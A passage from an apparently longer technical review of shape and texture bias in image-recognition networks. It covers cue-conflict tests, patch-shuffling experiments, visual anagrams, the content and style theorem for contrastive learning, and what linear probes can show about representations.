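A ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81% after training on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph was repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The architecture can therefore learn to classify by shape, but training on ordinary ImageNet does little to encourage this. BagNets, CNNs that process only small windows of the image, provide further evidence. A BagNet with windows of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 10% of the repainted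 ones.

### Training data and augmentation

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether random cropping of training images contributes to texture bias. The standard procedure sometimes crops a photograph to as little as 8% of its area. A crop that small usually cuts through an object's outline but leaves much of its surface. When they cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

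Shape bias also rose at every step when colour distortion, blur, noise, larger crops, stronger distortion and longer training were added one after another to a baseline of random crops. It finished at 62.2%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Networks trained on pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so nothing about CNNs seems to prevent them from learning shape.

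When interpreting the component maps, Yarici and colleagues suggested that SimCLR relies more on shape because of its augmentations. Hermann and colleagues froze a SimCLR encoder, trained a classifier on top and measured a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for a supervised network. A supervised network trained with SimCLR's augmentations scored 40.4%. The augmentations therefore account for the difference better than the contrastive loss does.

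But "relies more on shape" overstates the change, because SimCLR lost more texture answers than it gained shape answers. The share of images that received the shape label rose from 13.5% for the supervised network to 17.3% for SimCLR, while the share that received the texture label fell from 48.2% to 29.4%. That fall alone would have raised shape bias to 31%. The same pattern is clearer in a network trained to detect how far an image had been rotated. It gave the shape label to 14.2% of images, almost the same as the supervised network, yet its shape bias was 32.3%.

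### Removing a component instead

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three objections to the cue-conflict images and the way participants gave their answers. First, the "texture" includes colour and fragments of shape. A boat repainted with chairs, for example, contains recognisable bits of chair. Second, style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so a CNN that pools evidence from every position will receive more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category. Third, participants answered by clicking on outline icons of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape. The third objection applies only to the human score, and icons seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 percentage points. The first two are more serious because they concern the images given to the networks.

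More generally, the component that wins a conflict may not be the one the classifier needs. Suppose a classifier adds 3 points for a category when its texture is present and 2 points when its shape is present, then picks the category with the most points. An ordinary cat gets 5 points for "cat". It gets 2 without its texture and 3 without its shape, so the classifier picks "cat" either way. A cat with elephant skin gets 2 points for "cat" and 3 for "elephant", so the classifier picks "elephant". Its shape bias is therefore 0%, even though it can do without texture completely.

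Burgert and colleagues therefore weaken one component at a time and measure how much accuracy a network keeps. They use two transformations for each component:

- For shape, they cut the image into a grid of square patches and either shuffle the patches or rotate each one in place.
- For texture, they smooth the image with a Gaussian blur, which softens everything, or a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but tries to leave strong edges alone.
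- For colour, they turn the image grey or swap its red, green and blue channels.

A set of 800 photographs was compared before and after each shape or texture transformation to check that the transformation affects the right component. The texture score averages the variation in brightness within small windows and the amount of fine detail in the whole image. The shape score averages two measurements of how well the edges match those in the original. A score of 1 means no loss.

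| Transformation | Meant to weaken | Texture score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch shuffle | Shape | 1.000 | 0.176 |
| Patch rotation | Shape | 1.000 | 0.293 |
| Bilateral filter | Texture | 0.521 | 0.796 |
| Gaussian blur | Texture | 0.349 | 0.662 |

Gaussian blur removes about two-thirds of the texture by this measure, but also about a third of the shape. The main experiment used a bilateral filter, which removes less of the shape but leaves half the texture. The shape score also counts edges within a surface, so it's hard for any texture filter to get a perfect shape score.

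The texture scores of 1.000 for shuffling and rotation don't rule out added texture, because the formula caps each measurement at 1 and can therefore show only a loss. Both operations should add fine detail to the image, because they create sharp borders between patches that don't belong together.

### What people and networks kept

The main experiment used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories. Most were those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so they were easy, at least for that network. Each of the 20 participants saw one version of each photograph, either the original, a 3 × 3 shuffle, a 6 × 6 shuffle, a smoothed copy or a grey copy. The answer buttons showed names instead of icons and included one for "not clear".

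The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. Burgert and colleagues call the 3 × 3 shuffle global shape suppression and the 6 × 6 shuffle local shape suppression. The second ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the first but had longer training and stronger augmentation. ConvNeXtV2 is a more recent CNN. The CLIP encoder is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others.

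| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the filter smoothed the texture but only 28% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and that older CNNs depend heavily on local shape. The same architecture kept 62% after the shuffle when trained with the modern recipe, so better training reduces this dependence. CLIP came closest to the human results.

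The result held for 88% of classes when the test was repeated on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the 6 × 6 shuffle impairing classification more than smoothing did. Corn, zebra, guacamole, spider's web and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape. Most of these have a repeated pattern that remains intact within a single patch.

The results also varied with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks on five collections each of natural photographs, medical images, and aerial and satellite images. Shuffling reduced accuracy the most for natural photographs. The medical networks depended more on colour, except for one trained on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing hurt the aerial and satellite networks much more than the others, and they also lost accuracy without colour.

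Part of this difference comes from training. In the main comparison, most of the natural-image networks started from weights learned on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks started from scratch. When the satellite networks also started from ImageNet weights, they lost up to 20% less from smoothing the images or removing their colour. The labels probably matter too. A picture of farmland still shows farmland after shuffling, so a network needs outlines less to recognise it.

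### False edges and familiar damage

Some of the damage from shuffling could come from the borders it creates. Burgert and colleagues tested this by copying only the grid lines from a shuffled image onto the original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% after the full shuffle. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% with the lines and 35% after the shuffle. As they conclude, false edges can't explain the whole effect.

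But for the standard ResNet-50, drawing the lines caused almost half of the total loss. The lines also interrupt real contours, so false edges don't account for all of that loss. Even so, the difference between older and newer networks in the main table may partly reflect how well they tolerate a grid.

Another explanation is that some networks may have been trained on images with similar damage. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some augmentations resemble their transformations. One of these, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, which creates false borders. According to the training settings they list, four of the eight CNNs were trained with CutMix. Those four kept 44% to 65% of their accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle, while the other four kept 22% to 42%. This difference fits the explanation, but it doesn't prove that CutMix is the cause, because the two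 groups also differ in other ways.

The paper also notes that the transformations weaken a component without removing it completely, that shape and texture can't be fully separated, and that people saw each image only briefly and chose from a small set of categories. Incomplete removal especially matters for the texture result, because keeping 80% of accuracy when about half the measured texture remains is weak evidence that a network doesn't depend on texture.

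### Local shape or large texture

On images 224 pixels wide, the standard ResNet-50 performed fairly well after the 3 × 3 shuffle, which leaves patches about 75 pixels across, but badly after the 6 × 6 shuffle, which leaves patches about 37 pixels across. Most of the loss therefore involves structures that fit inside a 75-pixel patch but not a 37-pixel one. The finer grid also has ten internal lines instead of four, so it adds two and a half times as much false border.

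In a photograph where an animal fills the frame, a structure about 50 pixels across might be an ear, an eye with the fur around it, or a group of spots. Burgert and colleagues count parts of an object as local shape and define texture as repetitive patterns, fine surface detail and rapid local variation. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, even if it contains small shapes, so they count a wall of bottles as a texture.

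A network that recognises objects by pieces about 50 pixels across, and depends little on how the pieces fit together, could produce both sets of results. On the cue-conflict images it would find many pieces of the texture's category, because style transfer spreads them over the whole picture. It would do badly on the 6 × 6 shuffle, which cuts the pieces up, and fairly well on smoothed images, where the pieces remain.

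The experiment shows that the standard ResNet-50 needs intact structure at a certain scale, though whether that structure counts as "local shape" depends on the definition. The result counts against the idea that CNNs depend mostly on the fine grain of a surface, but it does not show that they depend on whole outlines. The network kept 83% of its accuracy when the 3 × 3 shuffle broke up the outline, and people kept more, so neither needs an intact outline to recognise most objects. Testing several grid sizes between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6, with the same total length of false border in each, would locate the critical scale more exactly.

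### An audit of the cue-conflict images

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, went back to the 1,280 images and asked people to name both the shape and the texture in each one they saw. People named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. They also agreed little with each other on texture, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some images contain far more of one component than the other. When style transfer combined a keyboard with elephant skin, for example, the keyboard became unrecognisable, so a network that answers "elephant" for that image hasn't shown a preference for texture over shape.

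They also object to the shape bias formula because it doesn't reflect how much a network recognises overall. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures correctly has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that identifies 80% and 20%, ten times as much of both. The rise in SimCLR's shape bias was a milder case of the same problem.

Their last objection is that the test counts only its own categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the scoring may discard "rabbit" and record "cat". This seems to affect the ratio less than the other problems do. When Kim and colleagues allowed all labels, the standard ResNet-50's shape bias fell only from 22% to 18–19%.

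Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, contains 6,000 pictures of 20 categories, and no picture sets shape against texture. Ten of the categories, such as hourglass, are easy to recognise by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry, by texture. The shape images are white contours on black, drawn after blurring the inside of the object. The texture images are rearranged patches from inside the object, so they should contain none of its outline. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

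Each score is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all labels. If the correct label comes first for one image, second for another and hundredth for a third, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3 = 0.50. Kim and colleagues call this "sensitivity", but it measures recognition, not how far a vector moves. The table compares ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways.

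| Training | Shape recognition | Texture recognition | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, random crops | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| Supervised, ordinary and repainted images | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
| SimCLR v2 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 25% |
| DINO | 0.67 | 0.53 | 16% |
| Adversarial, strongest version | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

The standard network recognises shapes and textures about equally well, although the cue-conflict test makes it look strongly biased towards texture. SimCLR v2, a later version of SimCLR, recognises shapes only slightly better than the standard network but textures much worse, which matches the earlier pattern of lost texture answers. DINO, a self-supervised predecessor of DINOv2, recognises shapes clearly better, yet its shape bias on the cue-conflict images is lower.

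The last row shows most clearly that shape bias, because it is a ratio, can rise even when a network gets worse at recognising shapes. Adversarial training exposes a network to images with small changes designed to fool it. The strongest version in the comparison raised shape bias to 74%, but the network recognised both shapes and textures less well than before.

A weakness of REFINED-BIAS is that Kim and colleagues validate it partly by checking that it gives the results they expect, such as a stronger preference for shape after contrastive training. By the same standard, they judge that the suppression measure of Burgert and colleagues fails, because it doesn't show the expected preference after training that encourages shape. But a benchmark should help test whether these training methods have the expected effect.

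The results also depend strongly on the choice of categories. With less distinctive categories, the expected effect of training for shape disappeared (p = 0.92, compared with 0.018 for the chosen ones). Shape and texture are tested on different categories, so the scores compare, for example, recognising an hourglass by its outline with recognising a strawberry by its surface. They measure what a network can recognise when little besides shape or texture is available, and are weaker evidence of which one it uses in a photograph that contains both.

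### Visual anagrams

The grid shuffles test whether a network can recognise an object after its large pieces are rearranged. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, test whether it can use the arrangement itself to recognise an object. They made pairs of images from the same 16 square pieces, which form a wolf, for instance, in one order and an elephant in another. A network that only counted textures and parts could not tell the two images apart.

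An image generator called a diffusion model produces the pairs. It starts from random noise and removes the noise a little at a time, guided by a text description. At each step, it computes a correction that would make the image more like a wolf, rearranges the pieces, computes another that would make the result more like an elephant, and combines the two. The final pieces are 64 pixels wide in an image 256 pixels wide.

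The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network labels both images correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would get about 1 pair in 81 right. The published scores are all close to multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the test has 72 pairs and that small differences between models mean little.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models. ResNet-50 scored 17%, and a vision transformer trained with labels scored 24%. The highest-scoring models were self-supervised or language-trained transformers, including DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, and they approached human performance. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP learn from images and captions, as CLIP does. One version of SigLIP scored 78%, although its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower than the label-trained transformer's. The 2018 evidence about CNNs therefore doesn't apply to these newer encoders.

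Training on repainted images and adversarial training both greatly increased shape bias but had little effect on the anagram score. Across all the models, shape bias accounted for about 41% of the variation in that score. A network can have a high shape bias by learning to ignore texture, which doesn't help it recognise how the pieces are arranged.

As with the shuffled photographs, a network could identify the object from the joins between the pieces. If a particular join appeared only in the wolf, the network could learn to detect it and ignore the rest. BagNets would be well suited to this, because their small windows can cover a join but not a whole object. Three BagNets scored between 1% and 6%, so the joins alone seem to provide very little information about the object.

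A further experiment limited how far information could travel inside DINOv2. The anagram score dropped sharply when each patch in one of the middle layers could draw information only from patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when each could draw only on patches further away. This supports the idea that the model recognises these objects by relating distant parts.

The anagrams and the grid shuffles measure different abilities. CLIP kept 96% of its accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle and people kept 97%, so neither needed the arrangement of large pieces to recognise familiar objects. The anagrams show that people and some CLIP-like encoders can still use the arrangement when nothing else distinguishes the objects. An encoder that does well on both tests presumably has information about both the parts and the whole, and a single score on a scale from texture to shape can't describe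 it.

The anagrams are also unusual images, generated from prompts for objects painted with a simple black texture on a grey background. Doshi and colleagues note that the image generator may be able to produce only some kinds of arrangement. They tested the arrangement of whole objects, so the scores don't measure how well a model represents the shape of a single part.

### From labels to representations

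Nearly all of this evidence consists of the labels that models assign to images. An encoder trained without labels, such as the SimCLR encoder that Hermann and colleagues tested, needs an added classifier to assign them, so the result depends on the classifier as well as the encoder.

A change of label is nevertheless good evidence about the representation. The classifier receives only the vector, so if altering the texture changes the label, it must have changed the vector too. But the vector can change without changing the label, as it did with the glaze of the invented cups. When a network keeps 92% of its accuracy on grey photographs, its vectors may still contain plenty of information about colour. Similarly, Hermann and colleagues could decode shape from networks that mostly classified by texture.

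In one experiment, Doshi and colleagues compared the vectors directly instead of using the classifier. They measured the cosine similarity between images made of the same pieces but showing different objects, and between images made of different pieces but showing the same kind of object. In the final layers of ResNet-50, images with the same pieces were more similar. In EVA-CLIP, shared pieces mattered in the early layers but made almost no difference by the end, where images of the same kind of object were more similar. Among DINOv2 encoders, which are trained without labels, those with higher anagram scores also grouped images more by object and less by pieces.

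## What theory says about which components survive training and can be recovered

Yarici and colleagues attributed SimCLR's low colour score to training on views with shifted colours, and Hermann and colleagues traced much of its shape bias to augmentations. Both explanations assume that an encoder learns to ignore whatever the augmentations change. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealised encoder in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021).

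### The content and style theorem

The proof starts from a function f that turns a list of hidden factors z into an image, x = f(z). An augmentation changes some factors, called style (s), and never changes the others, called content (c). If the only augmentation alters hue, hue is style, while outline, texture and position are content. The augmentations alone determine this division, regardless of what people find important.

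The encoder g outputs numbers between 0 and 1, and training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x̃ is the augmented image. The first term measures how much the two views' vectors disagree. H is entropy, which is highest when the outputs spread evenly over their range, so the second term prevents collapse. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum outputs h(c), where h is an invertible function. The vector then contains all the content and depends on nothing else.

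In an invented example, an object has an elongation c and a colour saturation s, which are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The augmentation draws a new saturation at random, and the encoder outputs one number.

| Output | Disagreement | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |
| (c + s)/2 | 0.042 | −0.193 | 0.235 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | −∞ | ∞ |

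Only the encoder that reports elongation avoids both penalties.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The function f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the image determines every factor. This fails if one object hides part of another.
- The factors are continuous, and every combination of them can occur.
- Each style factor has some chance of changing, and when it changes it can take any value near the original.
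- The number of outputs equals the number of content factors.

The factors don't have to be independent, which matters for photographs, where shape and texture often predict each other.

The proof has three steps. First, an encoder that extracts the content and spreads it evenly has zero disagreement and maximum entropy, so every minimiser must have both. Second, suppose the output depended on a style factor at some point. Because the encoder is smooth, the output would also depend on that factor nearby, where some pairs of views would differ in it, so the disagreement would be above zero. The output therefore depends only on content. Third, a smooth function that turns the content into an evenly spread output of the same dimension must be invertible, so it loses no content.

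SimCLR's loss approaches this loss as the number of other images in the comparison grows. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore think the theorem explains why contrastive training works, although real training uses finite batches and may not bring the loss to its minimum.

### Testing the theorem

The first experiment used simulated data with five content and five style factors, and tested how well both could be predicted from the trained encoder's output. The measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² for content was at least 0.98 in every setting. R² for style was 0.07 when the factors were independent and always changed, but 0.80 in the setting where style also depended on content. So an encoder can satisfy the theorem even when style can be predicted from its output. For example, if animals with a certain outline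 usually have fur, a probe could predict fur from a vector that describes only outlines.

For a more realistic test, the researchers made Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-rendered images that each show one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a hare, above a coloured floor and under a coloured spotlight. The objects differ in shape, so classifying them requires shape information. The researchers trained one set of encoders with ordinary augmentations and another on pairs of images rendered separately with different values for chosen factors. The second method matches the theory more closely. The table gives classification accuracy for the object and R² for the other factors.

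| Difference between views | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered with new hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The results for colour matched the prediction well. Background hue disappeared whenever the views differed in colour. Some information about object hue remained, probably because each class in the collection has its own typical hues, so the class partly predicts the hue.

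The prediction for shape held up less well. Colour distortion leaves the object's shape unchanged, so the encoder should have kept the class, but class accuracy was only 42%. With small crops alone it was 14%, no better than guessing, and the representation encoded the background hue instead. This is the colour shortcut that Chen and colleagues had suspected in SimCLR. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that image-level augmentations also add variation absent from the rendered scenes, and that an encoder can use whatever stays constant under that variation in place of class.

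Their results don't support their conclusion that combining crops with colour distortion isolates class as the only content. With small crops and colour distortion, R² was 0.56 for the object's rotation and 0.93 for the spotlight's position, which the collection sets independently of class.

In practice, how much colour survives depends on the training method as well as the augmentations. A repeat of the experiment with Barlow Twins used the same small crops and colour distortion. At the usual value of λ, which weights the penalty for correlated outputs, R² for background hue was 0.85 and class accuracy was 81%. With λ ten times larger, R² was 0.16 and accuracy was 99%.

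Another test used over a million real images of objects on a robotic arm. Colour distortion again removed most of the information about the background's colour. The test reveals little about shape, because even a supervised network trained on the original images predicted shape with an R² of only 0.25.

### Why colour can survive colour jitter

SimCLR distorts the colours of each view separately. With probability 0.8 it applies jitter, which changes brightness, contrast and saturation and shifts the hue by up to a fifth of the colour circle in either direction. With probability 0.2 it then turns the view grey. A view therefore keeps its original colours with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and both views in a pair keep theirs about 2.6% of the time.

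In theory, even an occasional change to colour is enough to remove it from the representation. An encoder that gave both views in every pair the same vector would have to do so for a photograph and its grey copy, however rarely they were paired. Real encoders don't match every pair exactly, and colour can help them identify a view's partner among thousands of other images. Both views keep some colour in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. Because the hue shift is limited, partners usually have more similar hues than unrelated images do. The shift is also the same across the whole view, so a strawberry's red flesh and green leaves stay about 120° apart on the colour circle.

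An encoder with spare outputs may also preserve colour. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave an encoder more outputs than there were content factors, it used the extra ones to encode style, which raised the entropy of its output. SimCLR's projection head has 128 outputs, but nobody knows how many content factors a collection of photographs has, so it is unclear whether any of those outputs are spare.

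The theorem also applies to the output of the projection head, where the loss acts, but researchers keep the layer before it. Chen and colleagues suggested that the head could discard colour or orientation while the earlier layer retained it. In the experiment that compared how well each layer predicted rotation, they also tested other changes to the image:

| Prediction | Guessing | Before the head | After the head |
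|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or grey | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Original or noisy | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

The head removed most of the information about noise and edge filtering, but hardly any about whether the view was in colour. So some colour information survives even where the loss acts directly. This experiment doesn't show how well either layer represents particular colours, because the classifier only had to tell colour from grey.

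Von Kügelgen and colleagues instead argued that the earlier layer works better because it keeps content that the head drops, rather than style. When rendered views differed only in their hues, position was content, yet R² for one coordinate of the object's position was 0.88 in the earlier layer and 0.15 in the final output. But the earlier layer sometimes kept more style too. With small crops and colour distortion, R² for background hue was 0.58 in the earlier layer and 0.02 in the final output. Sharma, a co-author, later wrote in *Towards Disentangled Representation Learning in Practice* (2024) that style was significantly easier to decode from the earlier layer. That layer had 100 outputs and the final one had eight, so its size may explain part of the improvement.

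Another account is that the head is roughly low-rank, so it compresses the vectors into fewer directions and makes them less dependent on style. *Deciphering the Projection Head* (2023) notes that this may not explain why a fixed head that isn't low-rank also improves results.

### Evidence about shape in contrastive encoders

The theorem predicts that contrastive encoders keep shape if their augmentations don't change it. The evidence is mixed. In Zhuang's experiments, colour jitter on the test images reduced the contrastive encoders' accuracy by between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points and the supervised encoder's by 2.2. But the contrastive encoders did worse on silhouettes, which Zhuang attributes to the lack of an augmentation that changes shape as strongly as jitter changes colour.

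This explanation conflicts with the theorem, because an augmentation that changed shape would make shape part of style and encourage the encoder to discard it. A more likely cause is the random cropping that Hermann and colleagues tested. Crops can cut through an outline, so the outline is not purely content.

*Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning* (2021) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a contrastive encoder relied more on shape than two supervised ones did. It bases this on a comparison between the features of photographs and those of images showing only the object's shape.

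Researchers can also choose views that make an encoder more likely to keep a particular component. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes training that compares photographs with clusters of similar silhouettes. Other versions pair each photograph with an image of its surface reflectance, which leaves out the lighting, or with an image of its shading. By the logic of the theorem, training with silhouettes should lead the encoder to keep the outline, and training with reflectance images should lead it to keep surface colour and pattern more than shading.

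Captions can determine what counts as content for CLIP, as augmentations do for encoders trained on images alone. Sharma describes later work that extended the theorem to image-text pairs, where content is whatever the image and text share. If captions regularly mention colour, colour is content for CLIP, even though it is style for an encoder trained with colour jitter.

### Why similarities don't identify components

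An encoder that satisfies the theorem may still mix content factors. If shape and texture are both content, each output could be a mixture of the two, as long as the mixing is reversible. To explain a vector by its components, we also need identifiability, meaning that the data and assumptions determine each component uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reordering.

The similarities between images don't provide this. Let each row of a matrix W hold one image's component scores, so that WWᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of images. For any rotation Q, QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so

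(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

Suppose a black-and-white striped scarf scores 5 for stripes and 0 for red, and a tomato scores 0 for stripes and 5 for red. The rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) gives each image two new scores:

| | Stripes | Red | New score 1 | New score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf | 5 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| Tomato | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Under both descriptions, each vector has length 5 and the dot product between the scarf and the tomato is 0. But each new score mixes stripes with red. SimCLR's loss depends only on cosine similarities, so rotating all of its output vectors would not change the loss. Barlow Twins compares individual outputs, but once its loss is zero, the outputs are uncorrelated and the views agree, and both remain true after a rotation.

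Requiring scores to be non-negative rules out the −4. Because the scarf has no red and the tomato has no stripes, the only rearrangement left is to swap the columns. The components are therefore unique apart from their order.

Even when scores must be non-negative, different sets of scores can give the same similarities. Suppose two scarves, both striped and red, have stripe and redness scores of (4, 3) and (3, 4). Scores of (5, 0) and (4.8, 1.4) would give the same similarities, because each vector's length would still be 5 and their dot product would still be 24.

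A preference for sparsity, meaning as many zeros as possible, would lead to (5, 0) for one scarf and (4.8, 1.4) for the other. Swapping the two scarves' values would give an equally good answer. Both answers would be wrong, since each leaves one scarf with only one component. Non-negativity and sparsity therefore help most when some images really lack a component. Methods that factorise similarities use both constraints, and sparse autoencoders use sparsity in a similar way, but neither constraint guarantees the same answer every time.

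### What unlabelled images can't settle

A disentangled representation stores each underlying factor separately. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that, even with full access to the images, learning such a representation without labels is impossible in general without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

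Suppose, for example, that roundness r and redness q are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on 0. Then a = (r + q)/√2 and b = (r − q)/√2 are also independent and follow that curve. One program could draw objects from r and q, and another could draw the same objects from a and b. The two programs would produce any given image equally often, so no one could tell which pair of factors was the original, even from an unlimited supply of images. An encoder that separated r from q would be disentangled for the first program but not for the second.

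The theorem also covers other distributions. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that the theorem constructs a second set of factors, all of which change when any one of the original factors changes.

Locatello and colleagues also trained disentanglement methods and found that they couldn't reliably identify the well-disentangled models without supervision. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), also reports that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree. So even choosing the best model after training depends on labels or on a debatable definition of disentanglement.

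### Information that makes recovery possible

Pairs of related images can provide the missing information. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues studied pairs in which every factor can change in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021). According to Sharma, the theory requires the factors to be evenly distributed and the changes between paired images to follow a particular pattern. Under these conditions, contrastive training can recover the factors separately. The researchers tested this on renderings of a teapot whose position, rotation, colour and lighting varied.

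This result is consistent with the content and style theorem, in which an encoder discards whatever changes between paired images, because Zimmermann and colleagues draw the second image's factors from values near the first's. Two paired teapots are then more alike in every factor than two random teapots, so every factor helps to match them. Sharma reports that recovery still worked when the factors weren't evenly distributed, as long as they varied more across the whole collection than within a pair. But ordinary augmentations leave some factors unchanged, so they don't meet the condition that every factor must vary.

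The rotation problem remains if changes are equally likely in every direction, because rotating the factors leaves the pattern of changes the same. But if usually only one factor changes much at a time, most changes lie along the original axes, so the original description is the one in which changes are sparse. For example, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes one factor, but after a 45° rotation the same move changes both factors by about 0.71.

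Video may supply changes like these. Sharma describes an analysis of two video collections in which an object's position and size usually changed little between frames but occasionally jumped. This pattern makes video promising for separating position from size, but the analysis didn't measure texture or colour. An object's own colour and texture rarely change from one frame to the next, so an encoder trained on neighbouring frames might keep them but leave them mixed together.

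Sharma reviews later work that extends these results to any number of views and to several kinds of data. He also points out a gap between the theory and the evidence that a linear readout can decode individual concepts from large models. Finding a linear readout for one concept is a weaker result than recovering every factor up to a single linear transformation, and even the stronger result would leave the factors mixed.

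### Factors and human words

A uniquely recovered factor may not match a word such as "texture". The rendered collections make matching factors to words look easier than it is, because a programmer gave the software a separate setting for hue, which photographs don't have. A single factor such as wetness might alter several perceptual components by making a surface both darker and glossier. Texture might need separate factors for the direction, spacing and contrast of a pattern.

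The division between content and style can also fall within a single component. SimCLR blurs half of its views with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation ranges from 0.1 to 2 pixels. At 2 pixels, the filter removes more than 99% of the contrast from stripes that repeat every 4 pixels but only about 5% from stripes that repeat every 40 pixels. Fine stripes are therefore closer to style than broad stripes are, although people would call both texture.

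## What can be read out of a representation

The theory doesn't predict how much of each component a real encoder will keep. To find out, researchers usually train a linear probe.

### How a linear probe works

The researcher freezes the encoder, so its weights no longer change, and collects its vectors for images whose colour, shape or texture is already known. A simple classifier then learns to predict the component from the vectors. For a vector v, a linear probe gives each possible answer k the score

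wₖ · v + bₖ

and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights wₖ and the constants bₖ. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new images and compares it with guessing. If the component is a number, such as position, the probe predicts the number directly and the measure is R².

High accuracy from a linear probe shows that the vectors contain information about the component, and that a weighted sum can extract it from images like those in the test. The encoder may still not have learned the component during training. For example, the average redness of a photograph is a weighted sum of its pixel values. A network with random weights mixes the pixels together but may leave that sum recoverable, so a probe could predict redness from the vectors of an untrained network.

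Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, make this point more generally. They use a theorem about random features, which implies that if a network computes enough random functions of its input, some weighted sum of them will come close to almost any smooth target. In a simulation with two hidden factors, an untrained network needed only about 100 outputs for a probe to recover both almost perfectly.

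The basic control is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the encoder. Only the gap between the pretrained and untrained scores is evidence of learning. Kutluozen and colleagues tested this on three standard collections of simple objects. On the first, the average R² was 0.85 for the pretrained encoder and 0.61 for its untrained copy. On the second, it was 0.42 and 0.16, and on the third, 3D Shapes, the two encoders tied. These figures average over all the factors in each collection, so they don't give separate results for colour and shape.

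The comparison with an untrained network also depends on how the probe is trained. Training usually includes a penalty on large probe weights. If the untrained network's outputs vary little, the probe needs large weights to use them, so the penalty puts that network at a disadvantage. In one test, probes used representations from DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, to predict the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. With a fixed penalty, R² was 0.88 for the trained encoder and 0.33 for an untrained copy. Tuning the penalty raised the untrained copy's score to 0.66.

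Low accuracy shows only that this kind of probe failed with this amount of training data. A more flexible readout might succeed.

### How much of the vector a component takes up

A probe predicts a component from the representation vector, but its accuracy doesn't show how much of the representation the component accounts for. To measure that, Kutluozen and colleagues predict the vector from the component and calculate the share of the vector's total variance that the prediction explains.

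In the first version of the invented cup example, the three numbers were ±3 for glaze, ±1 for the handle and ±0.1 for colour. If the positive and negative values are equally common and the properties are independent, the variances are 9, 1 and 0.01. A probe can predict all three properties perfectly, but glaze accounts for about 90% of the variance, the handle for about 10% and colour for about 0.1%. A component's share of the variance, like sensitivity, reflects how far the component moves the vector.

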